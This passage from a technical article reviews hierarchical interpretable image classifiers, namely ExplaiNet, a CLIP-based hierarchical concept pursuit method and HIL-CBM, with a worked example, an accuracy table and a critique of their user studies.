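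A second model makes these intermediate decisions from a summary of the network's activations, so a prediction of "3" at level 5 doesn't mean that the network had already selected 3 by that level. The links between levels are also unreliable as a chain. If errors were independent and never cancelled out, all seven steps in the last column would be correct only 32% of the time.

An ExplaiNet was no less accurate than the corresponding 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 (91.88% versus 91.59%). However, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras tested only tiny images, and they ran the level-by-level analysis on MNIST.

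### Hierarchies of concepts

Concepts can form a hierarchy even if they all come from the same layer. "Animal" is more general than "cat", but that doesn't mean the network detects animals first. Two methods from 2026 organise their concepts from general to specific and take every level from the network's final features, so neither explains how one layer builds on another.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) starts from the vector that a vision-transformer version of CLIP produces for an image. Its hierarchy of classes and groups of classes comes from WordNet for ImageNet and from a language model for CIFAR-100. Each class is represented by the average vector of its images, and each group by the average of its children's vectors, much as a neural-backed tree averages class weights. The method then describes an image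 as a general group plus the differences that lead down to a class.

Suppose cat is (2, 0, 1) and dog is (2, 0, −1), which makes animal (2, 0, 0). Suppose also that vehicle is (0, 2, 0). A photo of a cat has the vector (2.1, 0.3, 0.8). The method compares it with animal and vehicle, picks animal, and subtracts 1.05 times that vector, which leaves (0, 0.3, 0.8). It then searches only animal's children. The difference between cat and animal is (0, 0, 1), and subtracting 0.8 times this leaves (0, 0.3, 0). The explanation is "animal, cat", and a linear classifier predicts the class from the coefficients 1.05 and 0.8.

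The example also shows a weakness in the published algorithm. The difference between dog and animal is (0, 0, −1), and −0.8 times this fits the photo equally well. The algorithm ranks children by the absolute value of their alignment and allows negative coefficients, so cat and dog tie. The same tie occurs at any group with two children if the group's vector is their plain average. The classifier can still use the minus sign to predict the right class, but the path shown to the user might include "dog" instead of "cat".

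Nguyen and colleagues plot their accuracies instead of listing them. Their method is competitive with other interpretable methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and more accurate on ImageNet when there are few training images per class. The concepts it recovers also match the correct path through the hierarchy more often. This comparison favours their method by design, because it can output only complete paths, while some competitors can combine "animal" with "vehicle". A matching path also doesn't show that CLIP used a concept such as "mammal" to recognise the cat.

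Group names don't describe anything visible, so Nguyen and colleagues also asked a language model to describe the differences. For polar bear and bear, it produced "thick matte white fur blending with snow". It worked from the ten phrases closest to that difference in CLIP's space, which included "white cue ball". The difference may represent little more than whiteness, with the language model supplying the rest. The paper has no user study.

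Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) did test their explanations on people. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* describes HIL-CBM, which has two levels of both classes and concepts. One set of concepts predicts a broad group such as "dog", and a more specific set predicts a class such as "Tibetan mastiff". A language model wrote the lists of concepts, and CLIP's similarity scores took the place of human labels in training. Both sets take the same feature maps from the end of the backbone. These are the accuracies with a ResNet backbone:

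| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, classes | 76.70% | 76.13% |
| HIL-CBM, classes | 75.35% | 75.54% |
| HIL-CBM, broad groups | 83.08% | 81.50% |
| Group implied by HIL-CBM's predicted class | 84.32% | 87.77% |

The model loses little accuracy on single classes, but the last two rows undermine the idea that it recognises a dog first and then the breed. On ImageNet, looking up the group of the predicted class gives the right group 6 percentage points more often than the model's broad prediction does. The class prediction doesn't use the broad one. A loss term encourages the two to agree, but they disagree on 15.6% of ImageNet images. The upper level affects the lower one only when a person corrects the group by hand, because the model can then restrict itself to the classes in that group.

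In the user study, 50 people rated explanations of 35 ImageNet photos from HIL-CBM and from an earlier model that has a single level of concepts. On a scale from 1 to 5, HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for how well the explanation helped people understand the classification, and the earlier model averaged 2.85. For whether people agreed that the explanation was accurate, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84.

People therefore seem to prefer explanations with two levels. Participants in the study didn't have to predict the model's output or find its mistakes, as they did in Wan and colleagues' surveys of neural-backed trees. The accuracy ratings are also hard to interpret, because the raters could judge whether fur and four legs are good reasons to call something a dog, but couldn't know whether the network had used them.
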